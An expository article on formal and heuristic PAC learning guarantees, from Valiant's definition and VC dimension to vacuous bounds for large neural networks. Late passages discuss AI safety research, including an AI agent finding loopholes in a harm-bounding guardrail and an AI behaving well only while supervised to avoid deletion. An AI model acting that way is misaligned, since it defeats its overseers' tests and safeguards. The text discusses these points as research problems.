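# Heuristic and formal PAC guarantees for learned predictors

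## What a formal PAC guarantee says

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee is a theorem that limits how often a predictor learned from examples will be wrong on new cases, and also limits the probability that this error limit fails. The idea belongs to computational learning theory, which studies what machines can learn, from how much data and in how much computing time. Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC model in 1984, and it is still the standard one.

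A *formal* PAC guarantee is proved at every step from a short list of assumptions. For large neural networks, the provable bounds tend to be very weak, so some researchers offer claims of the same form in which at least one step rests on argument or observation. Such a claim is a *heuristic PAC-style guarantee*. Its vocabulary and much of its appeal come from the formal kind, so judging it requires knowing what a formal guarantee establishes and under what assumptions.

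### Predictors, samples and error

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses the example of a man of "medium build". Suppose this means that he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. A learner who doesn't know those four numbers sees the heights and weights of randomly chosen men, each labeled "medium build" or "not", and has to produce a rule for classifying the next man.

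The learned rule is a *predictor*, a function produced by training that gives an answer (in other settings a probability) for each input. The true rule is the *target*. The *distribution*, usually written D, is how often each combination of height and weight occurs in the population, which the learner doesn't know. The theory assumes that the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every man comes from the same unchanging population and the choice of one doesn't influence the choice of the next. The *hypothesis class*, written H, is the set of predictors the learning method can choose from. Here it is the set of all upright rectangles on a chart with weight on one axis and height on the other, because a range of weights and a range of heights together mark out a rectangle.

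The *error* of a predictor is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh input from D. We cannot compute the error directly because D is unknown. The theorems below relate it to the number of mistakes the predictor makes on a sample, which we can count.

Two small numbers set how much failure a guarantee allows. The first, ε (epsilon), is the largest acceptable error, the "approximately" in the name. The second, δ (delta), is the probability that the guarantee fails to hold, the "probably". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains why a learner needs both. Exact correctness is usually out of reach because some inputs are so rare that only an enormous sample would include them. Chance can also always produce a highly unrepresentative sample, such as fifty men who all weigh 160 pounds, from which no method could recover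 the rule.

### Valiant's definition

The original definition, from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), differs a little from the one in use today. It treated concepts as yes-or-no functions of yes-or-no variables, and gave the learner random positive examples and an "oracle" that answered whether a particular input was positive. Under this definition, a class of programs is learnable if a single polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem) works for every program f in the class and every distribution over the inputs on which f outputs yes. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must find a program g in the same class that never wrongly outputs yes and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases.

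The one adjustable parameter h controls both the error ε and the failure probability δ. Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise, and that allowing errors in both directions might make sense in other circumstances. The modern definition, as Servedio gives it, makes both changes. Leaving running time aside, it requires an algorithm and a sample size m(ε, δ) that work for every distribution D, every target f in the class, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given m(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from D labeled by f, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a predictor whose error under D is at most ε.

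The order of the clauses means that the algorithm and the sample size are fixed first. An opponent who has studied the algorithm may then choose the distribution and the target, so the guarantee can't depend on any convenient fact about the population.

A PAC guarantee can hold for every distribution because the same distribution supplies the examples and determines the error. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) points out that an input with a low probability in training therefore has a low probability in the test as well. Valiant illustrates this with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S different types, in unknown proportions. Someone wants a sample that contains every type except, at most, types that together make up 1% of the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws, with h = 100 here, are enough to succeed with probability above 99%. For ten types that is about 2,900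 draws, whatever the proportions. This works because any type the sample is likely to miss makes up little of the urn.

"Every target in the class" is the more demanding clause, and it is the reason for having a class. If H contained every possible function, the labels in the sample would carry no information about the labels of other inputs. By the no-free-lunch theorem, for any learning method and any sample size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a target and a distribution on which the method has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Some other method would learn that same target. A learner therefore has to assume something about the target in advance, and in the PAC model that assumption is the choice of class.

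### The bound for a finite class

The simplest PAC theorem concerns a class H with a finite number |H| of predictors, one of which is the target. It applies to any learner that outputs a member of H that fits all m training examples. Blumer and colleagues give the full proof, which takes only a few lines.

Call a predictor *bad* if its error is above ε, and fix one bad predictor. A random example exposes it with probability greater than ε, so it gets through one example unexposed with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and it gets through all m with probability at most

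(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

The second step uses the fact that 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x).

That takes care of one bad predictor, but the learner might pick any of them. There are at most |H|. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the "union bound", which needs no assumption about how the events overlap). So the probability that any bad predictor at all fits the sample is at most

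|H| · e^(−εm).

If no bad predictor fits the sample, then everything that does fit is good, and it makes no difference which one the learner takes. It remains to require that this probability be no more than δ and to solve for m:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A rule with twenty on-off switches gives a class of 2^20 predictors, a little over a million. For this class, ln|H| is 13.86, and if ε = δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.61. Dividing their sum by ε gives about 1,850 examples. A single predictor with an error of 1% has roughly a one in a hundred million chance of fitting that many examples by luck. Multiplying that chance by a million predictors gives a total of about 1%.

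The formula also shows that increasing confidence takes far fewer extra examples than increasing accuracy. Cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand requires about 460 more examples, while cutting ε by a factor of ten multiplies the total by ten. Doubling the size of the class requires only 69 more.

One learner of this kind, which goes back to Valiant and which Servedio works through, learns rules of the form "condition A and condition B and not condition C" over n yes-or-no attributes. It starts with the strictest rule, which requires every attribute and its opposite. For each positive example, it removes every requirement the example violates. The remaining rule fits the whole sample. Each attribute may appear, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3^n such rules. With twenty attributes and the same ε and δ, the formula gives a sample size of about 2,660.

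Here the learner finds a fitting rule quickly, but the bound on m doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only the number of examples. That number grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so even the class of all logic circuits of moderate size needs only a moderate number of examples. But finding a circuit that fits them may take an infeasible amount of computation. Valiant already saw the reason in cryptography, where a good cipher is easy to run with the key, but nobody without the key can work out even an approximation of it from examples of its output.

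The union bound covers every predictor that the learner *might* have chosen, so H has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. A researcher who tries one class, dislikes the fit and moves to another has in effect used the union of the two, so the bound must use the larger ln|H| of that union.

### When the class may not contain the target

The derivation assumed that some member of H is exactly right. In practice there's rarely reason to believe that, and labels can also be noisy, so two men with the same height and weight might get different labels. The *agnostic* version of PAC learning drops this assumption. It lets D be any distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, and requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's predictor has an error at most ε above that of the best predictor in H.

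The natural method is to take the predictor with the fewest mistakes in training. For this to work, the share of training mistakes has to be close to the true error for every member of H at once. For one fixed predictor, a standard inequality of Hoeffding's bounds the probability that the two differ by more than ε/2 by 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding up over the class as before gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

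If the condition holds, the learner's choice can look better than it is by at most ε/2, and the best predictor can look worse than it is by at most ε/2, so their true errors differ by at most ε. For the class of 2^20 predictors with ε = δ = 0.01, this formula gives about 383,000 examples, some two hundred times as many as before, because it divides by ε² instead of ε. One mistake rules out a predictor that was supposed to be perfect, but telling an error of 30% from one of 31% takes many examples.

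The agnostic guarantee is also weaker because it bounds the learner's error only relative to the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong 30% of the time, a learner that is wrong 31% of the time still meets the guarantee. Expecting a low error requires a separate reason to think that the class contains a good predictor.

### What VC dimension adds

The medium-build example has infinitely many possible rectangles, so counting predictors is useless there, but the rectangles are still easy to learn. In Blumer and colleagues' method, the learner draws the tightest rectangle around the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so all its errors fall in the border between the two. The proof marks off four strips, one along each side of the true rectangle, each with probability ε/4. If every strip contains at least one example, the border has a total probability below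 ε. After m examples, a given strip is empty with probability at most e^(−εm/4), so the probability that any of the four is empty is at most 4e^(−εm/4). This is at most δ once there are (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples, or about 2,400 men at ε = δ = 0.01.

The general tool for such cases is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It replaces the number of predictors with a measure of their flexibility. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some predictor in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because they can produce all four labellings of two points, but no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Upright rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4, and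 linear separators in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases and under a mild technical condition, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. If d is finite, any method that chooses a predictor from the class that fits the sample meets the PAC guarantee, provided the number of examples is at least the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

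Because this formula is general, it can require many more examples than an argument made for a specific class. For the rectangles it gives about 33,000 examples, fourteen times what the direct argument needs. But it can also require fewer examples than the counting argument, even when the class is finite. For linear separators over n yes-or-no attributes, the required sample grows with n under the VC argument and with n² under the counting argument. Some dependence on d is unavoidable, since for every learner there are a target and a distribution that require a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε. For neural networks d is normally finite too, but, as Skalse notes, it is so large that the bound requires far more data than seems to be needed in practice.

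After decades of work, theorists have nearly closed the gap between the amount of data known to be sufficient and the amount known to be necessary. When the class contains the target, some methods that fit the sample need more data than the theoretical minimum. In 2016, Steve Hanneke found a complicated method that reaches the minimum up to a constant factor. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) gives a short proof that a very simple method does as well, which is to take the majority vote of three independently trained predictors that each fit their training data. In the agnostic setting, choosing the predictor with the fewest training mistakes already gives the best general rate, according to the survey of earlier results in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) connects the two settings with a learner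 that is optimal, again up to constants, whatever the error of the best predictor in the class. All of these results are for the worst-case distribution and target.

### A held-out test of one predictor

A much simpler method gives a guarantee of the same form for any predictor, however it was produced. We set some examples aside, use them neither to train nor to choose the predictor, and count its mistakes on them. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) sets out the theory of such *held-out tests*. When the predictor makes no mistakes on these examples, the guarantee can be derived in two lines.

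Suppose the predictor's error is some number ε. It then gets through m independent trials without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Set this equal to δ and solve for ε. With confidence 1 − δ, a predictor that makes no mistakes in m trials has an error of at most

ln(1/δ) / m.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) = ln 20, which is about 3, so the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A hundred trials without a failure support an error below 3%. Showing an error below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the exact calculation raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A better analysis can't avoid this requirement, because Langford's bound is essentially tight. A predictor whose true error is right at the limit passes the test with probability about δ.

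For tests with some mistakes, Langford uses the exact binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in a series of coin flips). In one of the tutorial's examples, a weather rule that always answers "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100, and at 90% confidence its true error lies between 0.30 and 0.47. Langford also warns against the common habit of reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations. This method fails when the error is small, which is usually the case people care about most. If a predictor makes no mistakes on the test, the method gives an interval of zero width, even though the true error may not be zero.

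The held-out bound is the finite-class bound with |H| = 1, so the ln|H| term in the earlier formula is zero and the required number of examples is ln(1/δ)/ε. At ε = δ = 0.01 this comes to 461 examples, against about 1,850 for the class of 2^20. The larger class needs more examples because the learner chooses its predictor after seeing the data. For the held-out bound to apply, the learner must choose the predictor without any knowledge of the test examples. Someone who runs a thousand predictors through the same test and keeps one with a perfect score has chosen from a class of a thousand, and must add ln 1,000, about 6.9, to the numerator.

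The penalty term in the bound can differ between predictors. In what Langford calls the Occam's Razor bound, the researcher gives each predictor a weight before seeing any training data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and the bound for a predictor of weight P uses ln(1/P) in place of ln|H|. If the "no rain" rule had a weight of 0.1 and the hundred days were training data, the interval for its error would widen only a little, to between 0.26 and 0.51.

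Testing is simple, but Langford argues that bounds on training are still useful because examples used for testing are lost to training, and for some problems the loss is severe. The number of test examples needed doesn't depend on how complicated the predictor is, which is a great advantage for complicated predictors, but it grows in proportion to 1/ε, so testing for very rare failures becomes impractical.

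### What δ ranges over

In a PAC guarantee, the probability in "with probability 95%, the error is at most ε" refers to the draw of the training sample. In the formal definition of Blumer and colleagues, δ limits the probability of drawing a sample that leads the learner to a predictor with an error above ε. Langford likewise notes that, throughout his tutorial, all the randomness is in the draw of the data and the results are classical confidence intervals. Once the data are drawn, the predictor has a fixed error that is either at most ε or not, so the guarantee doesn't mean that this particular predictor has a 95% chance of being good.

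The two readings can differ widely. Suppose a workshop builds a thousand predictors, each with a true error just above one in a million, and gives each its own test of 3 million trials. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so around fifty pass. All fifty certificates are false, but the theorem still holds, because it only limits the share of *tests* that mislead. The probability that a predictor is good, given that it passed, depends on how many bad ones were tested, which the mathematics of the test does not determine. Getting a probability for a particular predictor requires adding a belief about where it came from, and δ then has a different meaning.

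### What the error leaves out

A PAC guarantee bounds the average error over the population. An error of at most 1% could mean mistakes on a random 1% of inputs, or on every input of one particular kind that makes up no more than 1% of the population. The rectangle learner's predictor makes mistakes only on men just inside the limits, so it may be almost certain to misclassify a man of 184.9 pounds even though it is right about 99% of men. We know where these mistakes fall only because we know how the method works. The PAC bound doesn't specify which inputs fail or how much harm each failure does. A predictor with an error of one in a million will get about a thousand of a billion questions wrong, and those could be the most important ones.

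The average is also taken over D, so the bound doesn't apply to a distribution that supplied none of the examples. Servedio compares a learner facing such a distribution to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

The examples must also be independent draws. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the tutorial's model and says that the strength of every result there depends on it. Even the weather example doesn't quite satisfy it, because rain on one day makes rain on the next more likely. Langford regards independence as a reasonable approximation for days that are well apart. Whether it is reasonable in a given case is not part of the proof, and Langford leaves that judgement to whoever applies the theory.

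## What "heuristic" can mean here

The phrase "heuristic PAC guarantee" has no settled definition, and it means very different things under the two established uses of "heuristic". In complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, a heuristic algorithm is one that may fail on a small fraction of inputs. Complexity theorists prove exact theorems about such algorithms. Elsewhere in mathematics and science, a heuristic argument is one with a step that is plausible or agrees with experiment but has no proof.

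A "heuristic guarantee" can be a fully proved statement about a method that sometimes fails, which is what complexity theorists mean, or a partly unproved statement about a method that may never fail. A heuristic PAC-style guarantee is the second kind, because its argument has a gap. The first meaning still matters because complexity theorists' theorems can be worded almost exactly like claims with much weaker support.

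### Algorithms that may fail on a few inputs

For many important problems, nobody knows a fast algorithm that works on every input. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) surveys what algorithms can do when they only have to handle inputs drawn from some distribution. It defines a *heuristic* algorithm as one that always gives an answer, which is wrong with probability at most δ over the draw of the input. An *errorless heuristic* algorithm never gives a wrong answer, but with probability at most δ it outputs a special symbol meaning "fail".

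The errorless kind is more useful because its users know which inputs it failed on. It is also easy to convert to the ordinary kind. On a yes-or-no question, replacing each "fail" with a coin toss gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ/2. Converting the ordinary kind to the errorless kind requires a way to check answers. *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023) points out that if an efficient check exists, a program can apply it to every answer and output "don't know" whenever an answer doesn't pass. The same paper notes that PAC learning deals with the kind of algorithm that may err. A PAC-learned predictor with an error of 1% doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong.

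Saying that an algorithm fails on only a small fraction of inputs means little without specifying the distribution. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a theorem of Levin, Li and Vitányi about one unusual distribution. If a fast algorithm errs on at most 1/n³ of the inputs of length n under that distribution, then the problem has a fast algorithm that is right on every input. The distribution gives more probability to inputs with shorter descriptions, and "the first input of length n on which this algorithm errs" is a short description. An algorithm's errors therefore can't be rare under this distribution unless it makes none.

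### Heuristic PAC learning

The ordinary PAC definition requires success on every target in the class. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton relaxed this in 1993. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that the motive came from cryptography and complexity theory, where one random process often generates the target and another generates the inputs. Under the 1993 definition, the learner sees labeled examples of a randomly chosen target and must then label a fresh random input correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability is over the choice of target, the sample, the algorithm's own coin tosses and the fresh input.

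Nanashima's *A Theory of Heuristic Learnability* (2021) splits it into three numbers and calls the result *heuristic PAC learning*, or heurPAC. As well as ε and δ, the learner receives a number η (eta), the fraction of targets on which it may fail. For a given distribution of inputs, the requirement is

Pr over targets [ Pr over samples and coin tosses [ error ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − η.

The running time may grow only polynomially in the number of attributes, the length of the target's description, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/η.

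A learner that meets the three-number requirement with ε = δ = η = 0.01 gives a wrong label at most about 3% of the time on average, with 1% each for an unlucky target, an unlucky sample and an unlucky input. In the other direction, an average error rate guarantees all three limits only if it is as low as 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, because the mistakes could all fall on 1% of inputs, after 1% of samples, for 1% of targets.

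The order of the clauses matters here too. The 1993 definition allows a different algorithm for each pair of target and input distributions. Nanashima requires a single algorithm for all input distributions, but the targets on which it fails may change from one input distribution to another. *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (Karchmer, 2023) also requires a single group of targets, with total probability at least 1 − η, that the algorithm can learn under every input distribution. This stronger requirement permits *boosting*, which builds an accurate predictor from ones barely better than a coin toss by retraining on distributions that give extra weight to earlier mistakes. Under Nanashima's definition, boosting can fail because each altered distribution may have a different set of unlearnable targets.

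Results about these models are theorems. Nanashima proved that a simple algorithm can learn, in the heurPAC sense, functions that depend on only about log n of their n attributes, when all inputs are equally likely. Whether the same could be done in ordinary PAC learning was then a central open question. Nanashima also proved that if a class of efficiently computable functions is not heurPAC learnable, then a type of one-way function exists. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and cryptography depends on them.

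Karchmer's results show that learnability depends heavily on how the targets are chosen. Karchmer proved that when an efficient random process selects rules from any list of linear rules, an efficient algorithm can learn nearly all the resulting majority votes. But if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, there is a specially designed distribution over voting rules of the same type that no efficient algorithm can learn.

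In all of these results, the theorem itself states that the guarantee holds for "all but a fraction η of targets". A researcher may use the same wording because the method has worked on every target so far, but then the claim has not been fully proved.

### A guarantee with an unproved step

A claim is a heuristic PAC-style guarantee if it meets four conditions:

- It concerns a stated predictor, or a stated way of training one, and a stated distribution of inputs.
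- It gives values for ε and δ, and asserts that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- It comes with reasoning that leads from premises to that assertion.
- At least one step that the conclusion needs, whether a premise about the actual system or an inference, rests on argument or observation and has no proof.

"This model is very unlikely to do harm" is not a heuristic guarantee, because it has no numbers. "I'd put the error below 1%" has a number, but no reasoning that anyone could examine. Nanashima's theorems don't meet the last condition, because their proofs are complete.

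That last condition needs some care, because every theorem has premises that it does not prove. In the discussion under *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, one contributor describes a guarantee as a logical implication from assumptions, and sees nothing wrong with stating one as long as people recognize the assumptions. "*If* the examples are i.i.d., then the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ" is a formal result whether or not the examples are actually i.i.d. The classification into formal and heuristic applies to the claim someone makes about a particular predictor after dropping the "if" clause.

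To make a conditional guarantee unconditional, someone has to establish its premise, and sometimes the sampling procedure does this. If someone numbers a million stored records and uses a random number generator to pick 3,000 of them, they know that the draws are independent and come from those million records. But the procedure doesn't make tomorrow's records resemble today's, so a premise about tomorrow's records is an empirical claim.

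### How much of the claim has a proof

The table lists kinds of claims related to heuristic guarantees, ordered from those with a complete proof to those with none.

| Kind of claim | What has a proof | What rests on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem whose premises hold by design | The whole claim | Only that people followed the procedure |
| Theorem with a tested premise | The step from premise to bound | The premise, which has passed tests that could have refuted it |
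| Theorem with an argued premise | The step from premise to bound | The premise, which has only reasoning behind it |
| Limit theorem with no rate | That the error shrinks to zero as data or computation grows without end | Any figure for the amount actually available |
| Heuristic estimate | Perhaps some intermediate calculations | The figure itself, which further argument could overturn |
| Observed regularity | Nothing | That a pattern will continue |

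A held-out test on randomly selected records belongs in the top row. For the weather rule from the previous section, an analyst can test the premise of independence by checking whether wrong forecasts cluster on neighboring days in the hundred days of results. If they don't, independence looks more believable, but the check covers only one of many possible forms of dependence.

Some premises can be tested by random sampling, with a known failure probability. Suppose a theorem assumes that at most 2% of users are children. A random survey can establish this with a failure probability of 1%. Adding that 1% to the theorem's δ gives a bound that no longer has to assume the premise, at least for the population surveyed. Independence and "the future will be like the past" can't be tested this way, because we have no random sample of what they describe.

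A guarantee often depends on a premise that is argued rather than proved when its theorem describes an ideal predictor but the builders can only train an approximation. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* proposes a safeguard that blocks an AI agent's action when a bound on the probability of harm is too high. The paper lists as an open problem how to correct for mistakes in the learned predictor that computes the bound, including the possibility that the agent has learned to find loopholes in it. If someone simply argued that those mistakes were small, the bound would still be mathematically valid, but the claim about the real safeguard would be heuristic.

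The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to produce heuristic estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hope of estimating a network's probability of catastrophic failure from its internal structure and a description of its inputs, without observing any catastrophic cases. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents this approach as a combination of formal verification (proving that a program meets its specification) and the study of a network's internal workings. Such an estimate has less proof behind it than one from a held-out test, but it could in principle account for failures too rare for any practical test to find.

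The observed regularity at the bottom of the table might be a curve showing how a network's error on fresh data falls as the training set grows. The fall is often smooth, and a researcher may extend the curve to a size that nobody has tried. The resulting prediction can be more reliable than a guarantee from a theorem with a poor premise. The table ranks claims by how much of them has been proved, not by how likely they are to be true.

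### What δ may count

A heuristic guarantee has to state a δ, but δ can be the probability of any of several different events, and different evidence would show the stated value to be wrong in each case.

In the classical theorems, δ limits the share of random *samples* that yield a false bound. To test a δ of 5%, an experimenter can take a population in which every label is known, repeat the whole procedure on a thousand fresh samples, and count the false bounds. Up to about fifty would be consistent with the claim. A hundred would refute it, because the count's standard deviation is only about seven. Since the theorem is proved, the fault would then lie in a premise or in the software.

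The η of heuristic PAC learning is a share of targets, so checking it means drawing many targets and running the learner on each. Redrawing the data for one target doesn't help, because a target that the method can't learn stays unlearnable. Bogdanov and Trevisan make a similar point about randomized algorithms, which can fail because of a bad input or a bad coin toss. Repeating the run many times and combining the answers removes nearly all the coin-toss failures but none of the bad-input failures.

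Outside theory, the usual difficulty is specifying the distribution of targets. Skalse explains that worst-case bounds exceed the errors seen in practice because they allow for data chosen to suit the learning method as badly as possible, while typical problems suit it well. This is plausible, but it gives no testable δ until someone specifies how to draw a typical problem.

Training a neural network also involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so δ may be the share of *training runs* on the same data that go bad. The direct way to check this share is to retrain the network repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute for large networks. If five out of five runs are good, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of runs go bad. In the PAC definition that Goldberg and colleagues use, a proved δ covers the sample and the algorithm's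 random choices together.

δ may also be a *degree of belief*. Someone thinks it 95% likely that one particular predictor has an error of at most ε. *research update towards a law of iterated expectations* introduces the tools ARC wants to build through analogies with such subjective probabilities, as well as with proof checking and conditional expectations. If a later test finds that the error is above ε, that is some evidence against the person's judgement, but events with a probability of 5% do happen. A long record is much better evidence. If someone attaches 95% to two hundred such claims and forty turn out false, when about ten would be expected, the 95% was too high. No such record exists for a new type of system. A degree of belief, unlike a share of samples, can also change in response to a new argument without any new data.

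Many heuristic guarantees mix these quantities. Suppose a theorem gives a δ of one in a million over samples, and a careful reader thinks its premise is 90% likely to be true. Before anyone draws the sample, the theorem justifies about 90% confidence in the result. Nearly all of the doubt is about the premise, and a larger sample would not reduce it. Quoting "one in a million" as the chance that the whole claim fails would be seriously misleading.

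### Four cases near the boundary

Suppose the operator of a chatbot picks 3,000 queries at random from last month's log, none of them used in training, and reliable judges find no wrong answers. By the held-out bound, the chatbot's error on last month's queries is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. This is a formal guarantee, even though nobody has to understand the network to get it. *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook, covers this kind of mathematics under concentration inequalities, which limit how far a measured average can stray from the true one. A claim about *next* month's queries is heuristic, because it also depends on users continuing to ask the same sorts of questions.

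Arguments from "flat minima", by contrast, try to explain why a network works but often give no bound. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its mistakes, and a flat minimum is a setting of the weights that can shift a little in any direction without the mistakes increasing much. The argument is that such weights don't need to be specified precisely, so the predictor is in effect simple, and simple predictors that fit their data tend to do well on new cases. This argument contains no ε or δ, so it isn't yet a guarantee of any kind. It would become a heuristic guarantee if someone measured the flatness, converted it into a degree of simplicity, and used that in the Occam's Razor bound without proving that the conversion was valid. If the conversion were proved and the premises held, the guarantee would be formal.

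A valid theorem can also have a premise that is false in practice. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares observes that tests on a simulated circuit board would not have exposed this possibility if the simulation left out radio reception. If a million random tests on such a simulation succeeded, the bound they supported would be a correct theorem about simulated boards. Extending it to real boards would require the false premise that the two behave alike. The extended claim would still meet the definition of a heuristic guarantee, but it would be a bad one.

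A theorem can sometimes be repaired when a premise is only slightly false. For example, if every set of inputs is at most one percentage point more likely in use than in the test, then the error is also at most one percentage point higher in use. *Towards a Theory of Out-of-distribution Learning* (2021) defines a learning task so that the distributions in learning and use can differ, with identical distributions as a special case.

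The last case is a proof that a method's error shrinks to zero as its data grow, with no indication of how fast. In Valiant's example of an urn of marbles, anyone who keeps drawing will eventually see types that make up 99% of the urn, however many types there are. But the number of draws needed depends on the number of types. The 2,900 draws that are enough for ten types miss at least 99.7% of an urn with a million equally common types. Someone who doesn't know the number of types therefore can't tell from the limit theorem whether their sample is large enough. A PAC guarantee needs the sample size m(ε, δ), so convergence alone doesn't qualify. An argument that the urn "surely has no more than fifty types" would provide a sample size, but the resulting guarantee would be heuristic.

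### The exchange under "MIRI's Approach"

In the discussion beneath Soares's post, people use the phrase "PAC-style guarantees" but expect different things from it. In the post, published on the forum LessWrong on July 30, 2015, under the name So8res, Soares argued that extensive testing of a superintelligent system is essential but insufficient, and that its builders also need to understand why its search for solutions should yield only satisfactory ones. A commenter called jacob_cannell asked why people couldn't test AI systems while they were still childlike and keep the safest designs. A user whom the site now shows as anonymous, and whom Soares and jacob_cannell call eli_sennesh, replied that such tests require safety guarantees that remain strong as the system gains resources. The user added that formal verification of learning systems, with bounds in the style of PAC learning, "should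 be quite doable".

When jacob_cannell objected that safety isn't an all-or-nothing property that anyone can guarantee, eli_sennesh explained what the word meant. With probability 1 − δ, the system would depart from what its data had taught it only a small fraction of the time. The builders would choose ε and δ and then calculate how much data to supply. (The comment gives the fraction as 1 − ε, which would let the system go wrong almost always. It clearly meant ε.)

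This is a promise of a formal guarantee, with δ as a share of samples, but the thread contains no such theorem for a generally intelligent system. The main reason given for expecting one was that PAC learning is the foundation of machine learning. Another commenter, YVLIAZ, thought this too optimistic because PAC theory covers only learning from labeled examples, not learning over time. Even finite automata, very simple machines, are not learnable in the model, and nobody knew whether DNF rules (such as "A and B, or C and D") were learnable in polynomial time under every distribution. eli_sennesh agreed that bounds for more complicated settings were an open research problem, but wanted a proof before calling them impossible.

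The difficulty in YVLIAZ's examples, automata and DNF rules, is computing time, not the number of training examples. Heuristic PAC learning and its variants can help with this, and Karchmer later proved that an efficient algorithm can learn nearly all DNF rules drawn from certain natural distributions. jacob_cannell thought the proposal could be interesting if it used approximate error bounds instead of formal verification, which is close to asking for a heuristic PAC-style guarantee.

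The most damaging objection to any such guarantee came from a commenter named Manfred, who was answering the proposal to test childlike systems and didn't mention PAC bounds. An AI system that depends on its makers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because they will delete it if it doesn't. Each well-behaved trial is then only weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer depended on them, and further trials add little, since the same motive could explain them all. A million good trials under supervision support a tight bound on the rate of bad behavior *under supervision*, but applying that bound to an unsupervised system requires assuming that supervision makes no difference, which more supervised trials can't test.

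## How far proved bounds reach for large neural networks

An image classifier with 25 million parameters is small by current standards. Suppose its builders store each parameter as a 32-bit number and train the network on 1.28 million labeled photographs. Each possible network is then a string of 800 million bits, so the hypothesis class has at most 2^800,000,000 members, and ln|H| is about 555 million. The finite-class argument, in its agnostic form, says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

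error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For m = 1.28 million, the square root is about 14.7. The choice of δ barely affects this value, since ln(1/δ) is only 4.6 at δ = 0.01. An error cannot exceed 1, so a limit of about 15 is a *vacuous bound*, meaning that it is true but excludes no possible error.

More data would reduce the square-root penalty very slowly. It would take 277 million photographs to bring the penalty down to 1, and 111 billion to bring it down to 0.05. A shorter description of the trained network would help much more. If a coding scheme fixed in advance could describe the network in 37,000 bits, less than five kilobytes, the penalty would be 0.1 with the original 1.28 million photographs.

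A held-out test avoids the problem. With 50,000 further photographs and δ = 0.01, the penalty for a single predictor is below 0.01. But such a test doesn't explain why the network works. Much of deep learning theory since 2016 has been a search for bounds that use only the training data and explain why large networks do so well.

### Networks that fit random labels

The count of 2^800,000,000 might overstate what training can reach. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce mistakes on the training set, could in effect be limited to a much smaller class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one, and kept the networks and training settings the same. Random labels are unrelated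 to the photographs, so a method limited to simple rules should have failed to fit them.

A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on training images with random labels and 9.78% on test images, where guessing gives 10%. On the true labels, the same network reached 100% in training and about 86% in testing, or 89% with standard techniques against overfitting. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

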